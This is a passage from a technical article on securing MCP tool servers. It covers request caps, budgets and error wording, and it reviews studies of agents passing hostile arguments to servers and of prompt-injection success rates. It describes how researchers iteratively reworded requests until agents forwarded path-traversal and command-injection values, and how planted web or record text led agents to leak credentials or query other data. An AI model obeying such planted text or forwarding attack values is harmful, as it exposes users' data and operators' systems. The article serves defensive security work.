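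The backends were simulated and the tasks were selected, so these multiples don't predict an average bill. In OverServe, the attacker writes the user's prompt, so it isn't indirect prompt injection. The closest comparison in the experiment is LoopTrap, an earlier attack that distorts an agent's judgement of whether it has finished. Yu and colleagues found that LoopTrap caused 2 to 10 times the normal number of calls when the agent was limited to 40 turns.

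For other attacks, Zhang and colleagues cite up to 142 times the normal token use when tools refer the agent to one another in a circle, and 6 to 7 times for a malicious add-on in a realistic installation of the agent OpenClaw. These multiples differ so much partly because the baselines do. The same number of extra tokens can be a huge multiple of the normal use for an 87-token task but add little to a task that takes 50,000.

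### Why a rate limit is not enough

MCP's specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, which slows down a loop but does little about a large call. TutorialEdge's *MCP Server Security in Go*, a programming tutorial, sets a limit of roughly 30 calls a minute. As an illustration, suppose a fetching tool has that limit and accepts lists of URLs:

- With 10,000 URLs in each call, 30 calls start 300,000 fetches a minute.
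- With a cap of 20 URLs per call, 30 calls start 600 fetches a minute.

If the average page were 100 kB, the operation cap alone would cut downloads from 30 GB to 60 MB a minute, with the rate limit unchanged. Even 600 fetches a minute could strain a small website if they all went to it, so a fetching server also needs a smaller limit on fetches to each site.

The tutorial's code is slightly less strict than its description. It adds one permitted call every two seconds but lets up to 30 accumulate, so a caller who has been idle can make about 60 calls in the first minute. The limit also applies to the whole server, so on a server with several users, one injected agent could use up everybody's calls.

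For three months in 2025, batching made tool calls harder to count. JSON-RPC, the message format on which MCP is built, lets a sender batch several requests into one array. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists batching among the additions in the version of 26 March 2025. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, implementations could choose whether to send batches but had to accept them. A limiter that counted HTTP requests would have counted a batch of a thousand tool calls as one request.

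The next version, of 18 June 2025, removed batching, according to the Model Context Protocol's changelog. It was removed more for simplicity than for security. Speakeasy's *MCP release notes* report that the maintainers saw no compelling use for the feature, although some users disagreed. Users had also asked why batching was necessary when jspahrsummers (2025) proposed the requirement in *Explicitly require JSON-RPC batch support*. A server that still supports the March version should count every entry in a batch as a separate call.

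Tools can still accept batches even though the protocol no longer supports batching. The QuantOracle server, which sells financial calculations, has a tool named `batch` that runs up to 100 computations in one call. PolicyLayer, which makes a proxy for MCP servers, suggests limiting the tool to 10 calls a minute, which allows up to 1,000 computations a minute. QuantOracle charges for each computation, so a full batch costs the user as much as 100 separate calls.

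A gateway in front of the server may not distinguish a small batch from a large one. Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP must include headers that name the method and the tool (InfoQ, 2026), so a gateway can count calls to `batch` without reading the message body. It has to read the body to count the computations in each call.

### Seven caps and where to enforce them

A server needs several limits because each way of exhausting it gets past some of them. The purple-mcp input would pass a limit on bytes, and a status check repeated 200 times would pass every limit on a single call.

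| Cap | Where to enforce it | Work that a tight value breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the request | In the HTTP layer, before parsing | Sending files as arguments |
| Items | In the tool, before the first operation | Bulk downloads and large scans |
| Nesting depth | In the parser | Detailed queries across linked records |
| Concurrency | In one pool for the whole server | Urgent jobs, which have to wait |
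| Deadline for the whole call | In the server, including all the work it started | Slow websites and long reports |
| Result size | While the data arrives | Long documents |
| Budget per user or task | In the server for users, in the host for tasks | Research with many steps |

The byte limit comes first because parsing a huge message already uses memory. MCP's official Ruby library used to read entire request bodies before parsing them, whatever their size, according to Snyk's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling Affecting mcp package, versions &lt;0.23.0* (2026). Version 0.23.0 refuses bodies over 4 MiB by default, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-67432* recommends a second limit in a proxy in front of the server.

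A size limit protects a server only if the code enforces it. The library mcp-framework had a setting for maximum message size, but versions up to 0.2.21 read request bodies without applying it, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-39313*. A developer who had set the value could reasonably have believed the server was protected. Testing with one message just above the limit would have exposed the error.

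For the number of items, JSON Schema has the keyword `maxItems`:

```json
"urls": {
  "type": "array",
  "maxItems": 20,
  "items": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
}
```

The model will usually keep to this maximum, but it can write a longer list by mistake or by following injected instructions, and a caller who contacts the server directly may never have read the schema. The server therefore has to apply the maximum itself and refuse any call that exceeds it before fetching the first URL. Some server libraries check arguments against the schema automatically, while others leave this to the developer.

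`maxItems` also counts a network range as one item, so a scanning tool should calculate how many addresses the range contains and compare that number with its cap, without first listing all 16 million addresses. Similarly, the schema doesn't measure how deeply braces are nested inside a string such as the ones purple-mcp accepted, so the parser has to count the levels as it reads them and stop at the maximum.

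Concurrency is the number of operations that run at the same time. The server should share one pool of slots across all calls, since a limit of five per call would still allow 500 simultaneous operations if 100 calls arrived together. The caller shouldn't be able to set the concurrency limit, as it can in SOCRadar's example with 10,000 threads.

A deadline has to cover the whole call. If each of 20 fetches has its own limit of 30 seconds and they run one after another, the call can take ten minutes. When the deadline passes, the server must also cancel the fetches it started, or they will keep using memory after the caller has received an error. An operator also needs a separate process that can stop and restart the server, because a timer inside the server can't run while the server's process is blocked. The TypeScript library's pattern-matching flaw blocked the process in this way.

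The result needs its own limit because a short URL can lead to a large file. The search server mcp-searxng had a limit of 5 MiB, but it relied on the size the website announced in advance. When a website didn't announce one, as many don't, the server read the whole page into memory, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xcqx-9jf5-w339* (2026). The library fastmcp had a similar flaw with uploads because it trusted the file size the caller stated. Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Denial of Service (DoS)* lists that flaw as fixed in version 3.2.4.

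A server avoids both errors by counting the bytes as they arrive and stopping when it reaches the limit. TutorialEdge's example reads a whole file and only then shortens it. This keeps a long text out of the model's context, but the server has already used the memory needed to hold the full file.

In outline, a tool that fetches several pages could combine these caps as follows. `fetch` stands for a function that checks each URL and stops reading at a given number of bytes:

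```python
slots = Semaphore(5)                     # shared by all calls

async def fetch_all(user, urls):
    if len(urls) > 20:
        return tool_error("At most 20 URLs per call.")
    if not budget.spend(user, len(urls)):
        return tool_error("Daily limit reached. Do not retry.")
    pages, bytes_left = [], 2_000_000    # for the whole result
    async with timeout(30):              # seconds for the whole call
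        for url in urls:
            if bytes_left <= 0:
                break
            async with slots:
                page = await fetch(url, max_bytes=bytes_left)
            bytes_left -= len(page)
            pages.append(page)
    return pages
```

The numbers are examples. The server subtracts each call's URL count from the user's budget before fetching the URLs, so that simultaneous calls can't all use the same remaining budget.

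### A budget that includes nested calls

The budget is the only cap in the table that limits a loop of small calls. It should count operations, or their price, including the work that a call starts elsewhere. If a tool starts an assistant for each of 20 items, and each assistant makes 20 calls, one call leads to 400. Another level of assistants would bring the number to 8,000. All the assistants have to draw on the original task's budget, because if each received a fresh one, none would exceed its limit.

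A tool server usually can't keep that account alone. It has access only to the calls it receives, and since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions to connect them. It can still count what each logged-in user consumes. The host is the natural place for a per-task budget because it can identify the running task and handles the calls to every server. A server that calls other servers has to count those calls itself, because they don't pass through the host.

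Zhang and colleagues reported the growing cost of retained results to the maintainers of MCP's Python library, who closed the report, saying that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. The maintainers are right about retained results, which the server can't control after sending them. But the host can't replace the server's caps, because it can't detect that one argument will start a million operations.

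In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested a set of limits in the host. The middle of three settings allowed 15 tool calls, 50,000 input tokens and $0.10 per session, with at most five tool turns in a row. It also stopped a session if its input grew unusually fast. All three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks tested. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the live tests are more informative. In those, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's size limit stopped the other two.

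A limit of this kind caps the loss but does not detect the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that their malicious servers adjusted to caps on tokens and calls and used as much as the caps allowed. In *Sponge Tool Attack* (2026), an attacker who rewrote the user's prompt also increased the number of steps, whether the budget was 15 calls or 40. An operator should therefore choose a budget that they could accept losing in full on every task.

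### What to tell the agent when a call is too large

The model reads a tool error before it tries again, so the wording can prevent or cause repeated failed calls. If the server accepts at most 20 URLs, the error message should state that limit. With a message such as "invalid input", the model may send 9,000 URLs after the server has refused 10,000, because the message doesn't include the limit.

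Even a clear message can lead to many more calls. A model trying to fetch 10,000 pages may split them into 500 calls of 20, which would take almost 17 minutes at 30 calls a minute. Each smaller call is valid, so only the budget can stop the series. When the budget is used up, the message should include instructions not to retry and to inform the user. TutorialEdge's rate-limit error uses the wording "Try again shortly", which would be wrong in this case. That wording suits a temporary limit, preferably with the number of seconds to wait.

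The model may ignore all of this, especially if the injected text contains instructions to continue. Refusing a call must therefore take the server almost no work, and refusals should count towards the rate limit. The host should end the task after a few identical refusals, because each attempt requires another run of the model even if the server does no work.

A server can also report a limit as a protocol error with a numeric code, which is more useful to the client program than to the model. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification leaves codes -32000 to -32019 to developers and reserves -32020 to -32099 for the protocol.

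### What a tight cap breaks

The host limits that stopped all 41 recorded attacks also interrupted legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the limit of five tool turns in a row interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then changed the rule to account for how fast the retained text was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows and still stopped the 41 attacks, but the $0.10 budget cut off seven workflows.

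Another test compared a fixed budget of $0.10 with one that could rise to $0.16 if the host verified that the task was making progress. The agents completed 13 of 24 tasks with the fixed budget and 22 with the flexible one. It's unclear how much the progress checks contributed, since the flexible budget was also larger. A cap that is slightly too low can waste money. All nine interrupted tasks had passed nine of their ten milestones, so the user had paid for most of the work and received no finished result.

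Luo and colleagues heard the same concern from agent developers. An agent that reviews scientific literature may have to download many papers, and a strict limit can leave the review incomplete. After the researchers reported a download flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited downloads to 100 MB per file and 1 GB per task folder, and the agent now deletes the folder when the task ends. Most papers are far smaller than 100 MB, so these limits leave room for an ordinary review.

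SOCRadar recommends putting larger jobs into a queue, where each job has a timeout and the operator can cancel it. The server then works through 10,000 URLs slowly, without keeping a call open or taking all the slots from other users. Permission for a larger job should come from the server's settings or the host's interface, not from a tool argument that injected text could set.

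## Experiments: whether agents pass hostile arguments on

An agent that reads planted text can exploit an unchecked tool only if it obeys the text and then sends the attacker's value to the server intact. In the TicketOracle test, two of the seven models did both at least some of the time, but that test had only one tool and one hostile URL. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *VIPER-MCP*. Their program, also called VIPER-MCP, looks for flaws in MCP servers and then tries to make a live agent trigger them. They ran it on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, which had received 67 CVE numbers by the time the results came out in May.

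### From an alert in the code to a visible effect

VIPER-MCP first analyses a server's code without running it. It uses CodeQL, a program for searching source code, to trace whether each tool argument reaches a sink, meaning a function that runs commands, sends network requests or uses files. It lists 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. If the argument passes through a recognised check on the way, such as one that resolves a file path, the program raises no alert.

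An alert gives only a file and a line number, but an agent calls tools by name. A second pass therefore finds the function that contains the line and matches it to a tool. The complete program triggered a flaw on 120 of 130 servers with known flaws, compared with 85 for a version without the second pass.

The program then starts the server and connects an agent to it. A language model reads the tool's schema and the relevant code, then writes four requests with the same goal in different styles, such as a step in a routine workflow or an attempt to diagnose a fault. Monitoring code inside the server records every call to a sink and the values passed to it, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

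After each attempt, another model separately scores whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the value got. VIPER-MCP rewords the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes the value if the tool was right but the value failed. The next round starts from the best of the four attempts.

During this search, a value that reaches the sink counts as a hit even if the operation then fails, for example because a file is missing. For the 106 flaws, Sun and colleagues also required the operation to produce an observable effect, such as a file's contents appearing in the agent's reply.

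Their list of assigned CVEs has 66 entries: 34 are command injection, 23 are path traversal, 8 are SSRF, and 1 combines SSRF and path traversal. In command injection, an argument becomes part of a command the server runs. The path traversal entries include filesystem-mcp-server and code-mcp, the two projects whose faulty text comparisons appear earlier. The most popular project on the list is bytebot, a computer-operating agent with 11,000 GitHub stars. Its file-writing tool put the path into a command that ran with administrator rights inside the agent's container.

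Some maintainers would dispute a few of the SSRF entries. Sun and colleagues excluded tools designed for privileged operations, such as running any command, but included mcp-browser-agent and url-download-mcp, whose names suggest they are meant to open any URL. The count of 106 is otherwise a minimum, because the program covers only three programming languages and three kinds of flaw, and it can't test a server that needs an unavailable outside service.

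### How agents rewrite odd values

Many attempts failed because the agent, though it called the right tool, changed the attacker's value before sending it. Analyzing the server's code can't reveal this. Sun and colleagues found it to be the main difficulty in confirming a flaw, more than finding the route from argument to sink.

The clearest example is lanhu-mcp, a server with a tool for managing project messages. The server takes the project ID from a URL passed to the tool and adds it to a file path. The developer expected the ID to be a number but never checked, so an ID containing `..` can lead out of the intended folder.

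VIPER-MCP used its first two rounds to get the agent to call this tool reliably, since the server has several tools with similar names. In the third round, it replaced the number with a bare traversal string, but the agent turned the string back into a number and sent a harmless URL. In the fourth round, VIPER-MCP put the string inside a well-formed URL, where the ID belonged. The agent passed it on, and the monitoring code recorded the string at the file operation. The fifth round produced a visible effect.

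The attack took longer against context-sync, a server that inserts a path into a command between quotation marks. An attacker has to close the quotation early to add a second command. VIPER-MCP produced a value in the right form in the third round, but the agent kept neutralising its special characters. After several more rewordings, the agent forwarded the value intact, and the attack had a visible effect in the eighth round. At four requests per round, the attack on lanhu-mcp took about 20 requests and the one on context-sync about 32.

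### Whether the rewriting protects a server

The rewriting does stop some attacks. An attacker who tries one odd value once will often fail. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers when it chose its next starting point by score, but on only 77 when it made less use of feedback and chose at random. Part of that difference presumably comes from agents that chose the wrong tool.

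However, the model corrects values that look wrong, and a dangerous value can look normal. The traversal string in lanhu-mcp stood out because the tool expected a number. An internal address looks normal in a URL field, as does an absolute path to a settings file in a path field. In a list of 10,000 valid addresses, no single entry looks wrong. The model's correction is probably most effective against command injection, which needs punctuation in unusual places, and least effective against SSRF and oversized batches.

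Reco, a security company, gives an example of such an ordinary value. Claude Fable 5 was working with sales records, and its system prompt told it to treat their text as data and never follow instructions in them. A note in one record contained an instruction to look up a different company's deals. The agent passed that company's name to the search tool, which routinely accepts company names.

An attacker can also test the injected text before using it. VIPER-MCP had the server's code and could read every message the agent sent, while someone attacking a stranger's agent can't see its messages or monitoring data. But the servers in the study are open source, so an attacker can install a copy, connect an agent and reword the text until the agent passes the hostile value on. This improves the odds of success, though the text may still fail against the victim's model or system prompt.

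The rewriting can mislead people who test a server. If a developer asks an agent to open a forbidden path and the agent sends a harmless one instead, the developer may conclude that the server refused the forbidden path. Sending the hostile value directly to the server avoids this mistake. The rewriting can also cause errors in legitimate tasks. For example, a file name may contain a quotation mark, and an agent that removes it will ask for the wrong file.

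Developers should therefore not rely on the model to clean up arguments when deciding what the server has to check. In lanhu-mcp, checking that the project ID contained only digits would have stopped the attack in every round, however VIPER-MCP worded the request.

### Refusing to write an attack and refusing to carry it out

Sun and colleagues also tested how much the choice of model matters. They used five models in two roles. One model wrote and scored the attacks, and another acted as the agent that called the tools. The figures show on how many of the 130 vulnerable servers each pair triggered a flaw:

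| Agent | Writer: GPT-5.4-mini | Writer: Llama-3.3-70B | Writer: GLM-4-32B | Writer: Qwen3-235B | Writer: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86 | 80 | 74 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 86 | 77 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 72 | 73 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 70 | 71 | 20 | 2 |

As the writer, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never produced a working attack because it refused to write them. But as the agent, it carried out attacks on 83 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, nearly as many as the other agents. The writer's instructions openly describe a vulnerability to exploit, while the agent receives what looks like an ordinary request from its user.

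The row totals, one for each agent, range from 247 to 269 hits, so replacing the agent changed little. The column totals, one for each model that wrote the attacks, range from 3 to 427. This is bad for defenders, because the attacker chooses that model. Haiku's refusals don't stop an attacker who uses GPT-5.4-mini, and a company would have gained little protection in this experiment by choosing Haiku as its agent.

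The strongest current models might behave differently as agents. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, and both are smaller, cheaper models.

### Two reasons for caution about VIPER-MCP

The attacker in VIPER-MCP may control the chat prompt. The published attacks are requests that a user could type, so an agent that carries one out is obeying its user. Attackers can have this control in practice, for instance when a company offers the public a chatbot that can reach its internal tools. But when the attack is text hidden in a page, the agent must also mistake a stranger's instruction for its user's. The 106 flaws prove that a hostile value can pass from the prompt to a sink, but they don't establish how often an agent would pass one on because of something it read.

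VIPER-MCP also did better than other scanners. It missed 7.7% of the 130 vulnerable servers, while MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a running server without reading its code, missed 63.8%. A Cisco scanner that judges mainly by tool descriptions missed 73.1%. But VIPER-MCP itself had found 67 of the 130 servers, so it was bound to do well on those. The other 63 came from public CVE records.

We can estimate from the published totals how much the choice of servers matters. Suppose that all ten of VIPER-MCP's misses and all of the rival scanners' successes were among the 63 servers that others had found, which is the best case for the rivals. VIPER-MCP would then have missed 10 of the 63 (about 16%), MCPSafetyScanner 16 (25%) and Cisco's scanner 28 (44%). The choice of servers therefore exaggerates VIPER-MCP's lead but can't account for all of it.

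VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two security experts had judged free of such flaws. MCPSafetyScanner wrongly flagged 56 of them and Cisco's scanner flagged 32, often because a tool had powerful but legitimate functions. That difference may matter as much as the miss rate to a developer who has to investigate each warning.

### When the instructions are hidden in content

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, examined the harder case, in which the attacker can only plant text where a tool will fetch it. They sampled 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. In controlled tests, they confirmed that 95 can carry an outsider's instructions into the model's context. Some of the other 82 may also be unsafe, since the team couldn't ethically or practically test all of them.

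A tool counted as vulnerable if the text could get through, whether or not a model then obeyed it. The result therefore doesn't depend on any particular model, but this also means 95 of 177 is not an attack success rate.

The team's program had flagged 143 of the 177 tools from their descriptions alone. The researchers then read the code of these 143 and found that 132 did not filter outside content, five filtered it partially and six filtered it effectively. Planted text was stopped more often by chance than by filtering. In 24 of the 38 cases where the code ruled out or weakened the predicted attack, the tool returned only data such as identifiers, counts or status codes, which leave little room for an instruction.

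In one test, they put test credentials in Chrome's storage and let an agent control the browser through an unmodified server. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the agent followed an instruction in the page's text. It called a tool that runs JavaScript and passed it a function supplied by the attacker, which sent the stored credentials to a remote server. The function still worked after the agent passed it on, although it was much longer and more unusual than a project ID. This was a single demonstration with a locally hosted model, so we can't estimate a success rate from it.

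### How often current models obey planted text

Several tests from 2026 do give success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest, a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to attack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and conceal it from the user, and 8,648 attempts did so. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The participants could read the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

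VentureBeat summarises the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. With a graphical interface and extended reasoning, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

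VentureBeat reports that single attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, and 2.09% with safeguards. The older model's perfect score in coding doesn't necessarily mean it was safer, because the attacks on Opus 4.8 came from a tool that adapts to the model's responses, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, from September, its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November card that again covers prompt injection in agents.

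In August, OpenAI updated its results for the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in content succeeded, on average, between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | Tools, coding and computer use | Rate per attempt | 0.5–8.5% | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
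| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
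| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Rate per attempt | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Rate per attempt | 2.94% | TechRepublic |

These percentages don't form a ranking, because the tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is a better result than 2.0% on a single attempt would be. Nor is it possible to convert one kind of figure into the other reliably. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

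1 − (1 − 0.178)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 95%

and 200 attempts would almost never fail. The measured figure for 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so attempts on the same target aren't independent. Some scenarios probably gave way quickly while others held out throughout.

VIPER-MCP's attacker may still have the easier task, even though OpenAI's figure for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05%, is far below its figure for hidden text. In OpenAI's direct tests, a user tries to override instructions that have priority over the user's own. VIPER-MCP's requests usually didn't have to override anything, because the agent had no instruction to avoid the call.

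The attacker's skill can affect the result more than the choice of model does. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, the humans succeeded in 13% of the indirect-injection scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A low success rate for human attackers may therefore be weak evidence that a model resists automated ones.

In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also succeeded in 44–81% of attempts against other models, while those that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the planted text would do best to test attacks on a strong one.

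Willison (2026) describes an encouraging result from a challenge in which people emailed an agent and tried to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. Nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts. A list of permitted URLs in the prompt had failed completely with Llama 3.3 70B on TicketOracle, so rules in a prompt may work much better with stronger models. But the challenge tested only one secret and one set of rules, and Opus 4.6 did far worse with a graphical interface.

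Models have clearly improved since 2024. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% when the agent called the same functions directly. The MCP total includes a type of attack that isn't possible with direct calls, but the gap was similar for manipulated tool responses alone (52.1% against 28.4%).

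Even a success rate of a few percent matters when an attacker can try often with little effort. An attacker who plants a product review gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate, 1,000 readings would lead to about 38 successes. Any single text would probably succeed much more or much less often, since copies of the same model tend to react alike. A real attacker may also write weaker text than OpenAI's testers. Still, the operators of a server with many users can expect some hostile arguments to arrive.

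### The gap for oversized batches

VIPER-MCP did not test oversized batches, because it looks for a single dangerous value that reaches a sink. The injection rates above combine many kinds of harmful action and do not separate out long lists or expanding values. The nearest evidence comes from the AgentDoS tests, but in those tests the attacker typed the request into the chat.

The model's output limit probably makes some of these arguments hard to deliver, because the model has to write out a list item by item. The agent in VIPER-MCP could write at most 2,000 tokens at a time, enough for about 130 URLs of 15 tokens each. A list of 10,000 URLs would need 150,000 tokens, and the model might well shorten it or stop early.

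A network range, a search depth or a nested query takes only a few tokens, so an output limit doesn't stop it. These values also look ordinary, so the model may be less likely to rewrite them. Researchers could test this with a method much like VIPER-MCP's. They would plant text that asks for a wide network range, let an agent read it, and count the operations the server starts on a closed test network.

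## Surveys of public tool servers, and the record of real attacks

Estimates of how many MCP servers have these flaws range from 82% to well under 1%. VIPER-MCP, for example, confirmed 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories, or about 0.27 per hundred. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Some count every server whose code uses a potentially dangerous function, others count servers that seem to lack a check, and a few count only attacks that worked in a test.

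### Where 82% and 36.7% come from

The 82% comes from a 2025 report by Endor Labs, a software security company, which analysed 2,614 MCP implementations. Kennedy (2026), in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, quotes the company's wording that 82% "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal". A server that opens files can fall into this group even if it checks every path first. MCP's reference Filesystem server would presumably still be in it after Anthropic's fix, because its purpose is to open files. Endor Labs says the functions it counted need careful security controls, so the figure measures how many servers need a path check. Kennedy gives figures of the same kind for code injection (67%) and command injection (34%), but none for SSRF or oversized requests.

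Other writers have turned this into a much stronger claim. *MCP CVEs Q1 2026*, a web page that tracks MCP flaws, reports that 82% of the implementations "were vulnerable to path traversal".

The 36.7% figure for SSRF comes from BlueRock Security's scan of more than 7,000 publicly exposed servers, according to the blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026). BlueRock seems to have counted servers that don't restrict which addresses they fetch. Petri reports that many servers had no such limits, including Microsoft's MarkItDown server. Stealing cloud credentials through MarkItDown also required the server to run on an Amazon machine with the older metadata service. A server among the 36.7% could therefore expose no cloud credentials, although an attacker might still use it to contact other internal machines.

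Securin, another security company, reports path traversal in 1,219 servers, nearly half of those it scanned. In its example, a tool for making presentations accepts any path as the location of a template.

### From 17,558 warnings to 93 flaws

For *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent based on Google's Gemini read the code of about 19,000 open-source repositories. The agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model, instructed to remove hallucinations and unproven cases, kept just over 15,000. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438, of which Oliveira and Fiser confirmed 93 by hand.

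Path traversal made up 19% of the confirmed flaws. It came third, after SQL injection and remote code execution, so SSRF had a smaller share.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the repositories, or 4%, contain an exploitable flaw. They divided 93 by 2,287, which gives 4.1%, and multiplied the result by 19,000. But the 4.1% is a share of warnings, and they applied it to repositories. If the Gemini agent had raised twice as many warnings, all the extra ones false, the percentage would have roughly halved without any server becoming safer. It makes more sense to apply the percentage to the 15,000 warnings from which the sample came:

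15,000 × 93 / 2,287 ≈ 610 flaws

About 116 of these would be path traversal flaws, or 0.6 per hundred repositories. The two totals are similar only because there were almost as many warnings as repositories. Fewer than 610 repositories would be affected, since the 93 confirmed flaws were in just 68 repositories.

The true number could also be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 warnings that the Haiku agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser's range extends to 1,650 mainly because they allow for the possibility that the agent missed 40% of the real flaws.

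Oliveira and Fiser also set aside 56% of the 438 warnings because the agent had ignored the context. Some of these concerned local servers, and the researchers reasoned that anyone who can talk directly to such a server already has more serious access to the machine. But an injected agent can pass the malicious argument to the server for the attacker, as in the case of `aws-mcp-server`. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of the flaws they set aside may be exploitable, and describe an attack in which a criminal redirects an agent's requests to a malicious model.

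### The same scanner at 90% and 19%

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 server entries from six registries, where developers list their servers. They scanned the code of servers from four of the registries. Their program uses the scanner Semgrep to find known dangerous patterns in source code, then checks whether each match is in code that a tool runs.

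The code scan found 833 vulnerable servers. The rate ranged across registries from 1.2% to 4.4% and was about 2.7% overall, out of about 31,000 entries. The scan didn't cover the other two registries, so dividing 833 by the full 67,057 entries would understate the rate at 1.2%. Li and Gao don't separate path traversal or SSRF from other flaws.

They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and agreed with the program on 37, or 90%. They read the code and accepted a flaw if a tool argument reached a dangerous function without any validation.

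Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their program, SCAN-MCP, uses language models to propose flaws and attacks, then filters the proposals with ordinary code. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. SSRF accounted for 3,067 of the reports, about 30 for every hundred servers, although one server can have several. The paper counts path traversal within a broader category, faulty access control.

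The researchers took a sample of 100 servers and tried each reported attack in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 124 of 150 (83%), but warn against treating the full total as a measure of how common the flaws are. On the same servers, they confirmed only 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports (19%).

Semgrep did far better in Li and Gao's study partly because their program discarded matches outside the tools. The standard of proof also differed. Zha and colleagues required a working attack, and they counted a report as unconfirmed if the server needed a login or storage service they didn't have, though such a server may well be vulnerable in real use.

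### Hostile values sent to running servers

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested tools by sending them hostile values directly, without an agent. The paper's program, also called ToFu, is a fuzzer, which runs a tool repeatedly with slightly changed inputs. It uses the tool's description to choose values, such as paths with `..` for a file tool. For servers written in Python, it also records which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts.

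ToFu ran each tool for 60 seconds on 273 servers and reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers rejected 103 after manual review and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 were in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

That percentage includes other kinds of flaws, and two of them made up over two thirds of the 253 found. In 115 cases, the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58, an attacker could forge log entries. ToFu found 64 path traversal flaws and 7 SSRF flaws, which would affect at most 23% and 2.6% of the servers, even if each flaw was in a different server.

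Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 of the 640 servers he found running on the public internet in July 2026. His program flagged SSRF in 29 of these (7.0%) and manipulation of resource addresses, which includes path traversal, in 24 (5.8%). He calls these counts estimates. Separately, he checked individual findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds to maintainers.

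Some of the SSRF evidence is indirect. To avoid collecting real credentials, Padilla measured how long servers took to reply when he gave them the metadata service's address. One took 11.9 seconds, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds, and he concludes that it could reach the metadata service. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally replies almost at once, so the attempt may have timed out. The server lacked a check on the address in either case, but only a successful connection would have exposed credentials.

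### Six scanners on the same 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other scanners on their 273 servers, which shows how much the results depend on the method alone:

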